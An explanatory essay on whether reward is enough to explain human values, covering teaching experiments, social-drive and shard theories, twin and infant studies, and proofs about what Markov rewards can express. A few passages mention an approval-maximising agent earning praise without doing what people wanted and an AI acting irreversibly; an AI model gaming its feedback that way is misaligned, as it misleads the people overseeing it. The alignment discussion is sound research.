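Ho and colleagues tested whether teachers might think of shocks and biscuits as incentives but of praise and scolding as messages. They recruited 80 more people and gave 40 a purely physical scale, from a shock to a biscuit, and 40 a scale of scolding and praise. The type of scale made almost no difference, with 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second producing cycles. The bias towards communication also persisted in further experiments, where people taught a single dog that improved over time or a learner that responded to their feedback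 as they gave it.

A learner can make good use of such feedback if it treats each reward as a clue to what the teacher has in mind. In the model that Ho and colleagues use, the learner considers every policy the teacher might want and updates its beliefs according to

$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is a policy the teacher might be trying to teach, $h$ is everything that has happened so far, and $f_i$ is the feedback after action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. Suppose a dog thinks it equally likely that its owner wants it to go to the house or just to stay on the path. It steps backwards along the path and she scolds it. The scolding is evidence of what she wants, however little it hurts. If an owner who wanted the dog in the house would scold that step 90% of the time, and one who only wanted it to stay on the path would do so 10% of the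 time, the dog should now be 90% confident that she wants it in the house.

Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Punishment*, found that people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval but takes nothing from the offender to be as effective as one that imposes a loss.

These findings are about teachers and don't directly show how children learn. The teachers weren't perfect communicators either. Fifteen of the 39 rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, but another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. Still, the results are a serious problem for an agent built to maximise human approval. People design their praise for a listener who wants to know what they mean, and an agent that just collects praise will find ways to earn it without doing what they wanted. An agent with some other reward has less of a problem, because it could treat praise as one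 more observation and learn to interpret it. But it would have to work out what the teacher wants, which a number alone doesn't show.

### What a person like me does

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, go further and try to explain human conduct without any reward. They name the reward-is-enough paper's view as one they reject. Their theory starts from three questions that the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen used to describe how people decide: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? Leibo and colleagues think the brain contains something like a language model, trained on a lifetime of experience, which continues the pattern the situation begins. They don't think people literally recite the questions.

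For example, if Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana on the table, the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, the most likely continuation is that she eats the banana. If she grew up with a rule against eating apples, she will remember the rule whenever there are apples around, and after enough repetition she will avoid them without recalling it. The theory never assigns a number to the apple, the banana or Bob's friendship.

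The theory also treats approval and disapproval as information. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), a later paper by Leibo, Vezhnevets and several of the same colleagues, gives the example of someone who tells a friend that the prime minister has behaved inappropriately. The prime minister doesn't hear the remark, so it can't work as a punishment, but it affects what the friend thinks prime ministers should do, and perhaps how the friend votes. If people learn norms largely from such remarks, they learn them without being rewarded or punished themselves.

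Leibo and colleagues emphasize how arbitrary norms can be. In seventeenth-century Russia, religious dissenters accepted persecution rather than make the sign of the cross with three fingers instead of two. Neither gesture has any practical advantage. Norms also differ from one part of a person's life to another. Someone might belong to a whisky club that admires smoky Scotch and to a religious group that forbids alcohol. The religious group has no opinion about which Scotch is best, so the two groups' preferences can't be added up on a common scale. According to Leibo and colleagues, people instead follow one group's standards in some settings and the other's elsewhere.

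Leibo and colleagues draw a political conclusion from this. They think that people's moral disagreements are fundamental, and that societies hold together because they have laws, courts and manners for dealing with conflict. Some other thinkers treat moral disagreement as a kind of misunderstanding, and suppose that people would agree on a shared objective if they knew more and thought for longer. If Leibo and colleagues are right, humanity has no hidden utility function that a sufficiently clever observer could discover.

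The 2026 paper extends the argument to rationality. On this view, listing one's options, estimating their consequences and choosing the best is a procedure that economists and managers learn, and their colleagues disapprove when they neglect it. Other experts, such as Hadza bow makers, do without it. Their bows provide most of the meat their people eat, but researchers found that the makers were unaware of some of the trade-offs in the design. When asked why they made a bow in a particular way, most gave answers such as "it is the Hadza way". An engineer could describe a good bow as the solution to an optimisation problem, but the bow makers learned a design that earlier generations had mostly worked out, rather than solving that problem themselves.

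Leibo and colleagues concede that theories based on reward can also fit all the facts. They argue that such theories become too complicated, because the theorist has to invent a reward function for each case and then revise it when tastes change. A theory in which people pick up tastes from experience needs no such revisions. As the philosopher J. L. Mackie put it, people mostly approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, not the other way round.

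The theory looks simple partly because it starts with an adult who has already absorbed a culture. The 2026 paper acknowledges that it has less to say about how culture began or how a child develops before acquiring one, but those are the stages where a defender of reward would expect reward to matter. The theory is also so flexible that it is hard to test. Leibo and colleagues point out that if someone's thoughts include the sentence "the goal is to maximize quarterly profits", completing the pattern will produce profit-seeking behaviour. A theory that can imitate any reward maximiser is about as hard to refute as the claim that people are always maximising some reward. The theory's account of norms is more persuasive than its claim that reward is unnecessary.

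Learning a community's standards does not by itself make a person good. Leibo and colleagues note that slaveholding societies considered slavery appropriate. A theory of how people acquire values also has to explain how people in those societies came to accept slavery.

### Teachers as part of the environment

Silver and colleagues answer much of this by treating parents, teachers and customs as part of the agent's environment, so an agent that maximises reward should learn from them. Even Leibo and colleagues, who attribute the vast majority of human behaviour to social causes, say that accepting this doesn't require giving up reward. They cite several experiments in which agents trained on reward learned to learn from others.

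The variety of human values may also be less deep than it looks. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people value most things because they expect them to lead to something more basic. He is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never seen the stranger deal with one, because the scorpion threatens the stranger's health. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

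$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is the value it has in itself, and each impact is the difference it makes to the expected value of some further outcome $x_i$. Suppose a woman rates having the flu at −100 and being well at 0, and believes that a vaccination would cut her risk of flu from 20% to 5%. The vaccination is then worth 15 to her, even if she gets nothing from the injection itself. Someone who thought the vaccine useless would value it at 0, and the two could still have exactly the same basic values.

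This could account for some of the differences between societies. A Lamelara whaler who gives generously may want much the same things as a Machiguenga farmer who doesn't, but depend more on keeping the crew together. De Font-Reaulx also distinguishes a person's basic reward from the total value they place on an outcome, and warns that researchers who infer a reward function from someone's choices often confuse the two. If he is right, the experiments in small-scale societies may show that people value different things without showing that their basic rewards differ.

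The reply works well for whales and vaccines, but it explains much less about the sign of the cross. If both the dissenters and their opponents wanted the approval of their own community, or of God, as a defender of reward can say, then the same reward produced opposite values, and the people around them made the difference. Those people had learned the gesture from others before them. To explain why one group insists on two fingers, we have to look at the group's history, because its members would have the same reward function if they had grown up using three.

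If Martha cared only about approval, she would have read the diaries as soon as she was sure that her friend was asleep. She may have held back because she would have felt guilty, and avoiding guilt is also rewarding. But people feel guilty about different things in different places, so something in her upbringing must have connected guilt with reading diaries. Either learning has changed her reward function, or the function contains a fixed rule such as "feel bad about whatever your community condemns". With the fixed rule, one reward function could still underlie everything she does. But other people would determine what she feels guilty about, and the rule doesn't ensure that they would teach her to respect privacy rather than to support slavery.

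## The case that learned values rest on inborn rewards

A child could hardly learn a rule such as "feel bad about whatever your community condemns" from being scolded, because scolding bothers only a child who already dislikes disapproval. Defenders of the third position think this dislike evolved. In their view, people learn their values from one another, but only because they are born with rewards that make other people matter to them.

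Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) point out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that an animal's reward signals always arise inside the animal. A mother can smile at her baby, but the baby's brain has to turn the smile into a reward. If nothing in the baby's brain responded to smiles, the baby could not learn from them through reward.

### How evolution could select a reward

Before co-writing "Reward is Enough", Singh worked with Lewis and Barto on why animals have the rewards they do. They describe two searches, one inside the other. In the inner one, an animal learns during its life to get more of whatever its brain treats as rewarding. The outer one is evolution, in which reward functions spread if the animals that have them leave more offspring.

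A computer can imitate both searches. The researcher picks a reward function, gives it to a learner, puts the learner in a randomly chosen environment and lets it learn for a whole lifetime. A separate measure of fitness, such as the number of meals it ate, gives that lifetime a score. The researcher repeats this in many environments, averages the scores, and does the same for every other candidate. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average:

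$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\, E \rangle} \{F(h)\}$$

Here $A$ is the learner, $R_A$ is the set of reward functions it could have, $E$ is an environment drawn from the range $P(E)$, $h$ is the history of one lifetime, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history. The learner responds only to its reward and never sees its fitness score.

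The reward that leads to the highest fitness often differs from fitness itself. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) simulated a bird that lives for 10,000 steps on a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can detect it only from the same square. Each time the bird eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird's fitness is the number of worms it eats.

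With a reward of 1 for eating and 0 for everything else, the average bird ate about 1 worm in its life. A bird that moved at random ate about 61, and a bird with the best reward ate about 409. The best reward gave novelty nearly seven times as much weight as eating. The novelty term for an action was $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same situation, so it was 0.5 after two steps and 0.99 after a hundred.

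The bird that was rewarded only for worms did badly because of a flaw in how it learned. It planned with a model of the world that accounted only for what it could sense at that moment, so it couldn't represent having just checked a corridor. It kept expecting worms where it had once found them, and got stuck. Adding a reward for novelty kept the bird moving, though it didn't correct the model.

In an experiment from the 2009 paper, a simulated animal gained fitness only by eating, but it couldn't eat while it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that outperformed the best reward based on food alone also made thirst unpleasant, although water itself added nothing to fitness. But when the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the animals didn't eat often enough.

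Early humans may have depended on other people's good opinion for food, since a person whom the neighbours disliked might go hungry when the hunting was bad. Someone who could always work out the long-term consequences of a bad reputation wouldn't need to enjoy approval for its own sake, but small children can't work them out and adults often don't bother. Singh and colleagues think that making up for such limits is a major function of intrinsic rewards. They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that a person who fully understood the world would leave the most descendants by wanting only descendants.

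The framework also suggests how inborn rewards could fit with the cultural differences that Henrich and colleagues found. Singh and colleagues hypothesise that the reward function captures what stays the same from one environment to another, and that learning captures local detail. In another of their experiments, food always came in boxes, but the boxes were in different places for different animals. The best reward made opening boxes attractive in itself. When the boxes held no food for the first half of an animal's life, animals with this reward opened them anyway, so they already knew where to go when food appeared. Similarly, a liking for approval would be useful in any human society, but each child would have to learn what its own neighbours approve of.

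These results are in some tension with the claim in "Reward is Enough" (2021) that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities. Changing the bird's reward took it from 1 worm to 409. The results and the claim can both be true, because the claim concerns agents that are already good at getting their reward, and the bird was a poor learner. But people and animals are limited learners too, so the choice of reward may matter more for them than the pebble-collector example suggests.

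Each of these simulated worlds contained only one animal, and the researchers chose which features a reward could include. The experiments show that evolution could favour rewards for things that don't directly count as fitness, but finding out whether it gave humans rewards for social things requires evidence about the brain.

### Rewards for being liked

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a proposal by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, that divides the brain into two interacting systems. The learning subsystem learns from experience during the animal's life, a bit like an artificial neural network. The steering subsystem supplies inborn drives, such as those to eat when hungry and to avoid pain. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes (2025) argues that these drives include several social ones, and he places the steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem,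 deep in the brain.

A social drive is harder to build than hunger. Genes can't easily specify a penalty for "my friend thinks I'm a liar", because each child forms that idea from experience, and genes don't determine which brain cells will represent it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes suggests that the brain starts with an inborn sensitivity to crude cues that another person is present, such as faces, speech sounds, ways of walking and soft touch.

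Learning then connects people with feelings. A boy who is sad when he loses a game learns to associate losing with sadness. When he sees Drew lose, he associates Drew with sadness too, and the steering subsystem responds to that association. If Drew is a friend, the boy feels bad. Byrnes calls this sympathy reward, which is positive when a friend seems happy and negative when the friend seems unhappy. If Drew is an enemy, the sign reverses and the boy enjoys Drew's defeat.

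Approval reward works the same way when the other person's feelings are about oneself. People feel good when friends and people they admire think well of them, and bad when they don't. Byrnes uses it to explain why people seek credit, avoid blame and follow norms, and why they follow some people's norms but not others'. For example, thirteen-year-olds tend to copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, whose opinions matter less to them.

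He also thinks it shapes what people regard as their real desires. Suppose someone likes reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If her friends admire walkers and think reading is embarrassing, she will probably regard the walk as what she truly wants and the book as a bad habit. Among friends who admire readers, she would have the same two urges but blame restlessness for taking her away from her book.

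Most reward functions in AI research depend only on what an agent does and what happens in the world. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes says that human social rewards also depend on what the person is thinking. A person who imagines a friend's admiration gets a faint version of the pleasure of being admired. Byrnes guesses that people may do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and thinks the result is what we call pride.

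This could explain why Martha left her friend's diaries on the shelf. Even if she was certain that her friend was asleep, thinking about reading them also made her think about how it would look. Byrnes compares this to someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, who feels anxious despite knowing that the spider can't get out. He thinks approval reward will usually have some effect when nobody is watching, though perhaps not much.

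He is less sure that the effect would last if there were no chance of discovery. He reports that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, which makes his honesty look like fear of exposure. But he also writes in the 2026 notes that people can care about how they would appear to Jesus or to a cartoon character, even though nobody expects a cartoon character to find out what they did.

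### How much of this is hypothesis

The division between inborn rewards and learned estimates of future reward is standard in reinforcement learning, and many neuroscientists use it to describe animals. The social part of the account is far more speculative. Replying to readers of *Social drives 2*, Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, scientists haven't yet found the groups of brain cells he proposes for telling friends from enemies. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he says he is only trying to indicate what sort of mechanism researchers should look for, not to describe these instincts completely or accurately. His account is also still changing, and in June 2026 he added a note to an earlier essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, advising people not to bother reading it.

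The account also has a gap, which one of those readers pointed out. Approval reward explains why a person would be honest among people who admire honesty, but it doesn't explain as easily why anyone would punish a liar. Punishing liars wins approval only if onlookers already see it as a sign of caring about honesty, and they wouldn't in a group where nobody had ever punished a liar. The reader concluded that some other motive must have started the practice.

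Byrnes replied with a two-step explanation. First, everyone sees many everyday conflicts and learns that people get angry at what they dislike. For example, Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, but their parents will buy only one, so Alice gets angry with Beth for making her evening worse. Then Carol can show Doris how much she values honesty by getting angry with a liar. The explanation is plausible, but Byrnes says he hasn't worked out the mechanism that makes Alice see Beth as an enemy.

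Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* considers another explanation, that people may have psychological machinery specifically for learning the rules around them, following them and punishing anyone who breaks them. If the motive to follow norms is basic, it doesn't have to come from a desire for approval. This would fit the finding by Henrich and colleagues that some people in every population they studied paid to punish unfairness, but it requires more inborn machinery than an explanation based on approval.

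### Raising an AI in a loving family

In *Two paths forward*, part of a series on the safety of AI that learns as a brain does, Byrnes argues that a kind upbringing would not be enough to give an AI good values, because the result also depends on what is built into the learner. He points out that people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees in human families, with plenty of affection and firm boundaries, and says these attempts often end with somebody losing a limb. He also gives the example of a rock, which would not learn good values however lovingly it was raised.

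The rock example shows only that a learner needs some inborn equipment. The chimpanzee is a better example, because it learns well, feels hunger and pain, and still doesn't grow up to behave like a child raised in the same home. But its brain differs from a child's in many ways, so the difference in behavior doesn't prove that the chimpanzee lacks a social reward that the child has.

Byrnes quotes a related argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky argues that a child who becomes kind when treated kindly does so because evolution produced a mind that responds that way. An AI that wanted only paperclips would still want only paperclips after being raised with kindness. A designer would have to build the child's response into an AI deliberately, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be easier to build an AI that is kind regardless of how it is raised.

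Byrnes proposes instead that suitable social instincts and life experience could together give an AI good values. He thinks it is too early to say what that experience should be. He guesses that a loving family would probably work once the instincts were in place, but doubts that it would be necessary. Parents often influence their children's behaviour at home, but the children then move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better. An AI that kept learning might likewise drop the habits it was trained in.

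He grants that upbringing has some influence. Ideas of a good life differ across cultures and religions, and extreme neglect can do lasting harm. An AI might also do something irreversible, or alter itself permanently, before later experience could correct what it learned early on.

The argument applies to AI that learns mainly from reward. Byrnes treats language models separately because he thinks they get most of their abilities by imitating human text. A paperclip maximiser would value its parents' kindness only as a means to making paperclips, but a system trained to continue human text can reproduce kind behaviour without an inborn liking for approval.

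### Could cruder rewards be enough?

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner think that much simpler inborn rewards might be enough to produce human values. They call their view shard theory and present it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). Like Byrnes, they assume that most of what a brain knows comes from experience and that genes can't easily refer to learned ideas. They conclude that the inborn rewards are probably crude, such as a reward for the taste of sugar, and that human values grow out of these rewards as a child learns about the world.

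Pope and Turner's main example is a baby that happens to drink some juice. The sugar sets off a reward, which strengthens whatever led up to the drink, such as reaching for a pouch in front of the baby's face. After this has happened several times, the sight of juice makes the baby reach for it. As the baby learns more about the world, it starts to look for juice it can't see, and eventually it can plan a trip to the kitchen. They use the word "shard" for the collection of thoughts and habits that steers the baby towards juice in these situations. They think adult values are made up of many shards that developed like this, each active only in some situations.

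The same process could produce concern for people. A toddler gets food, warmth and relief from pain while paying attention to her father, so rewards that aren't specific to fathers would strengthen thoughts about him and about keeping him near. If she later came to value his happiness, that value would come from what she was thinking about when the rewards arrived. She wouldn't need an inborn circuit that tracks what he thinks of her.

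Shard theory requires the genes to specify less than Byrnes's account does, and it easily explains why people end up valuing such different things. It has more trouble explaining why nearly everyone comes to care about other people's opinions. It also has trouble with the chimpanzee, which gets food, warmth and relief from pain from the people who raise it in their home, as a child does. A defender could reply that the chimpanzee forms different ideas about those people, or that its crude rewards differ from a child's. Both replies are reasonable, but the second restores some of the inborn detail that shard theory leaves out.

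In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin defines a person's reward function more carefully, as their innate disposition to treat certain things as good or bad when they learn what to value. He gives food, sex and some social interactions as examples of inborn rewards, and injury and illness as negative ones. People have to learn to value ice cream, books, sports and particular friendships.

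Butlin then asks whether an AI should aim to give people lives high in reward. Such a life would have plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It might also include knowledge and skill, if people find learning rewarding in itself. But if reward is a signal inside the brain, a machine that stimulated the right brain cells could provide a high-reward life without friends or knowledge. So even a complete description of our inborn rewards might be a poor guide to what is good for us.

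Butlin also doubts that people have a single reward function. Psychologists widely accept that the brain has several systems for learning what is valuable, and these may use different rewards. Reinforcement learning may also be the wrong model of how people learn and choose, in which case they may not have reward functions at all. That would undermine both Byrnes's view and shard theory, but it would fit Leibo and colleagues' attempt to explain human behavior without reward.

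### Evidence from twins and babies

Psychologists had a similar dispute over curiosity. Many once thought that animals explore only because exploring has led to food or safety. Singh and colleagues describe why most gave up this view. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring is useful. Animals also normally lose interest in a signal for food once it stops predicting food, but the opportunity to explore stays attractive without any link to food. If a liking for approval is inborn, it should also appear early and outlast its practical benefits.

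Psychopathy, a condition marked by a lack of guilt and empathy, is another test of whether learned values rest on inborn rewards. If an ordinary upbringing and drives such as hunger were enough to produce ordinary values, it would be surprising to find people who had both and felt no guilt. Byrnes suspects that many such people have unusually low physical arousal, which weakens their social rewards but not drives such as hunger. He thinks some of them try to win pity so readily because, with weak social rewards, they don't mind what others think of them.

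Twin studies suggest that genes strongly influence these traits. In *Evidence for Substantial Genetic Risk for Psychopathy in 7-Year-Olds*, Viding, Blair and colleagues (2005) used teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of twins. Identical twins were much more alike than fraternal twins in how callous and unemotional they were. The researchers attributed about 67% of the difference between the most callous children and the average child to genes, and found little sign that growing up in the same home made twins more alike.

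This result counts against the idea that upbringing alone determines whether a child feels guilt, but it doesn't show that the genes act through a reward for approval. The genes might make a child less sensitive to punishment of every kind, and then shard theory could explain the result just as well. Byrnes's account predicts that callous children respond normally to sweets and pain but weakly to praise, so it would help to test whether they do.

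Twin studies also provide little evidence about where the content of values comes from. If everyone in a village makes the sign of the cross with two fingers, there is no difference for genes or family to explain, though every villager learned the gesture from other people. A trait can be highly heritable within one society and still differ between societies for purely cultural reasons.

The most famous evidence from babies has not held up well. For *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (2007), Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed babies a wooden character struggling up a hill while a second character pushed it up and a third pushed it down. Offered a choice between the helper and the hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. This looked like a preference for kindness in children too young to have been taught much about it. But when Lucca and colleagues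 repeated the test with 567 babies in 37 laboratories, in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024), about 49% chose the helper, as would be expected by chance.

There is better evidence for something simpler, an inborn interest in faces. Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991) found that babies less than an hour old turned their heads and eyes further to follow a face-like pattern than a scrambled one. This interest is one of the crude cues that Byrnes's account needs. It would also help shard theory, because a baby that looks at faces will often be thinking about people when a reward arrives.

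The evidence that some social tendencies are inborn is fairly strong, but the evidence for inborn moral preferences is weak. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also accept that some motivation is inborn, so they disagree with Byrnes mainly about how much. The inborn part could be as little as an interest in faces and a liking for touch, or as much as a set of circuits that respond to what other people feel and think.

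The answer affects how far a community could shape its children's values. A child whose only inborn reward was approval would have no reason to object to slavery if everyone around her accepted it. Sympathy reward would give her one, because seeing someone suffer would be unpleasant whatever her neighbours thought. But Byrnes notes that people often shut out another person's suffering when that feels better than sympathising, and a community can teach its children whose suffering to ignore.

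## Can a single number express what people care about?

A child may want food, her father's attention and her friends' good opinion all at once, but a reinforcement learning agent receives only one number, its reward, at each step. If a designer wants the agent to care about several things, that number has to reflect all of them. The reward hypothesis, which Sutton set out in 2004, implies that this is always possible, because it holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward.

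The reward hypothesis is a separate claim from the reward-is-enough hypothesis, but the two support each other. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and every goal amounts to maximising reward, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. The reward hypothesis also matters for the question about values, because if it is false, every reward function will leave out some of what people care about, however carefully the designer writes it.

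### Tasks that no reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* describes a hypothetical designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who will maximise whatever reward she chooses. Alice can define her task by listing the policies she would accept, by ranking policies, perhaps as excellent, tolerable and dangerous, or by ranking trajectories, which are particular sequences of situations and actions. For example, she might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point in under twenty. A reward function expresses a list if every policy on the list earns a higher return than every other policy. It expresses a ranking if the returns follow the same order.

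The paper deals only with Markov rewards, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, which depend on the current situation and action but not on anything earlier. For each of the three ways of defining a task, the researchers proved that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward works.

In an example from DeepMind's summary of the paper, a robot moves on a grid with an obstacle in the middle, and Alice wants it to go all the way round in either direction. If a Markov reward made both full circuits the best policies, the robot would have two best moves on the square just clockwise of the start. It could continue clockwise, as the clockwise circuit does, or step back to the start, as the anticlockwise circuit does at its end. The reward can't depend on how the robot reached the square, so the robot could step back and forth between the start and that square for ever and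 earn as much as it would by going round.

Suppose a robot visits two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each, and Alice wants it to press different colours. A Markov reward assigns a fixed value to each colour in each room. The two policies she wants (red then blue, and blue then red) together include each of the four possible presses once, and so do the two she doesn't want (red twice, and blue twice). Both pairs therefore have the same total reward, so at least one bad policy scores at least as high as one of the good ones.

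Both problems disappear if the reward can depend on what the robot did earlier. Alice could give a reward of 1 for a colour that differs from the previous one, or for each step in the same direction as the last. But the number of possible histories grows very quickly. A robot with four possible moves has more than a trillion different sequences of 20 moves, and it can't learn about each of them separately. In these two cases it needs to remember only the last colour or the last direction. The designer can treat that as part of the current situation, but somebody has to know what the robot should remember.

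These cases also arose when the researchers drew lists of acceptable policies at random, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some lists had no matching reward, and this was more common when the policies on a list differed more from one another.

The paper also gives Alice an efficient way to find a suitable reward or learn that none exists. Given a list of acceptable policies, the method calculates how often each one visits each situation, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then looks for a reward under which the acceptable policies score higher than the others. This requires complete knowledge of the environment, and the researchers proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.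 Alice would therefore need to know Bob's environment in advance, which is a demanding requirement for an AI meant to work anywhere.

### The conditions a goal has to meet

Bowling and colleagues ask what conditions a goal must meet for a reward to match it. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are whole sequences of observations and actions. Since actions often have uncertain results, the goal must also rank gambles between histories. Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s. The two proved that preferences meet these four conditions exactly when every outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the better of two gambles always has the higher average utility.

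The first condition, completeness, requires that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that human values meet this condition. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether people can compare goods such as happiness and justice. Being unable to compare two things is different from finding them equal. Suppose a woman can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician. If the careers were exactly equal for her, an extra £10 a year for lawyers would make law the better option. If it doesn't, no pair of numbers describes her preferences. She will still have to choose, but her choice won't show that she thought one career was better.

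Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Circular preferences usually look like a mistake in one person, but a group can have them without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a town must build a park, a library or a pool. One resident ranks them in that order, a second ranks them library, pool, park, and a third ranks them pool, park, library. Two of the three prefer the park to the library, two prefer the library to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the park. No reward function can match all three majorities, so a designer who wants to serve the whole town needs some other way to combine its residents' wishes.

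Under independence, a part that two gambles share should not affect which one someone prefers. If someone prefers an apple to a banana, they should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate. The economist Maurice Allais found a case where this seems less obvious. Many people choose a certain £1 million over a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also choose a 10% chance of £5 million over an 11% chance of £1 million. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which pays £1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, so no set of utilities fits both decisions.

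Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing people's goals from what they do to pursue them. That works well for someone who wants to save money and forgets, but it is less convincing for someone who understands the Allais choices and sticks to both because certainty matters to them. There is also some dispute about which gambles independence should cover. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies it only to chance events in the world, not to an agent's own random choices. This narrower rule makes a preference for acting unpredictably consistent with the conditions, when it would otherwise break independence.

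The last of the four, continuity, requires a break-even point. Suppose someone likes apples best, then bananas, then chocolate. Some gamble between an apple and chocolate must then be exactly as good as getting a banana for sure. If that gamble has a 70% chance of the apple, and the apple has a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0, the banana has a utility of 0.7. Continuity allows a single number to represent the preferences. It fails if some outcome is so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking.

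If preferences meet these four conditions, a reward that matches them always exists, as long as it can depend on the whole history. After a history $h$, the reward for a new event $t$ is simply the change in utility:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But working them out may require remembering everything that has ever happened, which no real agent can do.

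For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, which concerns time. They call it temporal γ-indifference. If event $t$ comes first and history $h$ follows, the condition ensures that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that can depend on the event. Roughly, an event can add or subtract a fixed amount and can make everything afterwards matter less, but it can't change which of two futures is better. Alice's button task breaks this condition, because pressing red in one room makes blue the better choice in the other.

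Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward matches someone's preferences if and only if those preferences meet all five conditions. They also published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof.

Ordinary morality often breaks the condition about time. Handing Beth £20 is right if she lent you £20 yesterday, and may be pointless if she didn't. Promises, gratitude, apologies and punishment also depend on the past. A designer can deal with this by counting debts and promises as part of the current situation, or by having someone who remembers them supply the reward. Goods that can't be compared are harder to deal with, because extra memory won't help an agent rank them.

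### Disasters, limits and risks

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies preferences that break continuity. For example, a designer might consider killing someone so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs every possible benefit. The paper proves that no single number can represent this preference, but a pair of numbers can. The first is the chance of not killing anyone, and the second is ordinary reward. The agent always picks the safest option and uses reward only to break ties.

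With a single reward, the designer could try a large penalty for disaster instead. Suppose a fast route gives a reward of 150 with a 2% chance of disaster, and a slow route gives 100 with a 1% chance. Any penalty above 5,000 makes the slow route better. But if two other routes differ in risk by only 0.001 percentage points, a penalty of 5,000 lowers the riskier route's expected reward by only 0.05 more than the safer one's, so the agent will take the riskier route if its reward is more than 0.05 higher. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may be enough when the designer knows the environment and it doesn't change. Otherwise, no penalty is certain to be large enough.

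Few people have such preferences, though. Someone who put avoiding death above everything else would never drive to a friend's house for dinner. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals that people can't trade off against each other may be uncommon in practice. For most purposes, a large but finite penalty may be closer to what people want.

People often set a limit and do as well as they can within it, and this can violate independence. Suppose a firm wants as much profit as possible while keeping its average emissions to at most 10 tonnes. Plan A makes a profit of 5 and emits 10 tonnes. Plan B makes 8 but emits 12, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose each plan has a 50% chance of being cancelled, which would mean no profit and no emissions. Plan A then averages a profit of 2.5 and 5 tonnes, and plan B averages 4 and 6 tonnes. Both are within the limit, so the firm prefers B. Bowling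 and colleagues conclude from a similar case that such objectives don't always fit their notion of a goal. But the firm's aim is easy to understand, and a critic could take the example as evidence that this notion is too narrow.

Caution about risk causes a different problem. Suppose chance gives an agent 0 or 1, and the agent can then add 0 or 1. An agent that always adds 1 averages 1.5, but its total varies. An agent that dislikes variation enough will add 1 only after getting 0, so that its total is always 1. Its best choice depends on what it has already received, and a Markov reward can't produce this behavior unless the agent keeps track of its running total. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for agents that keep track of it, which lets them pursue goals such as keeping the total within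 a certain range.

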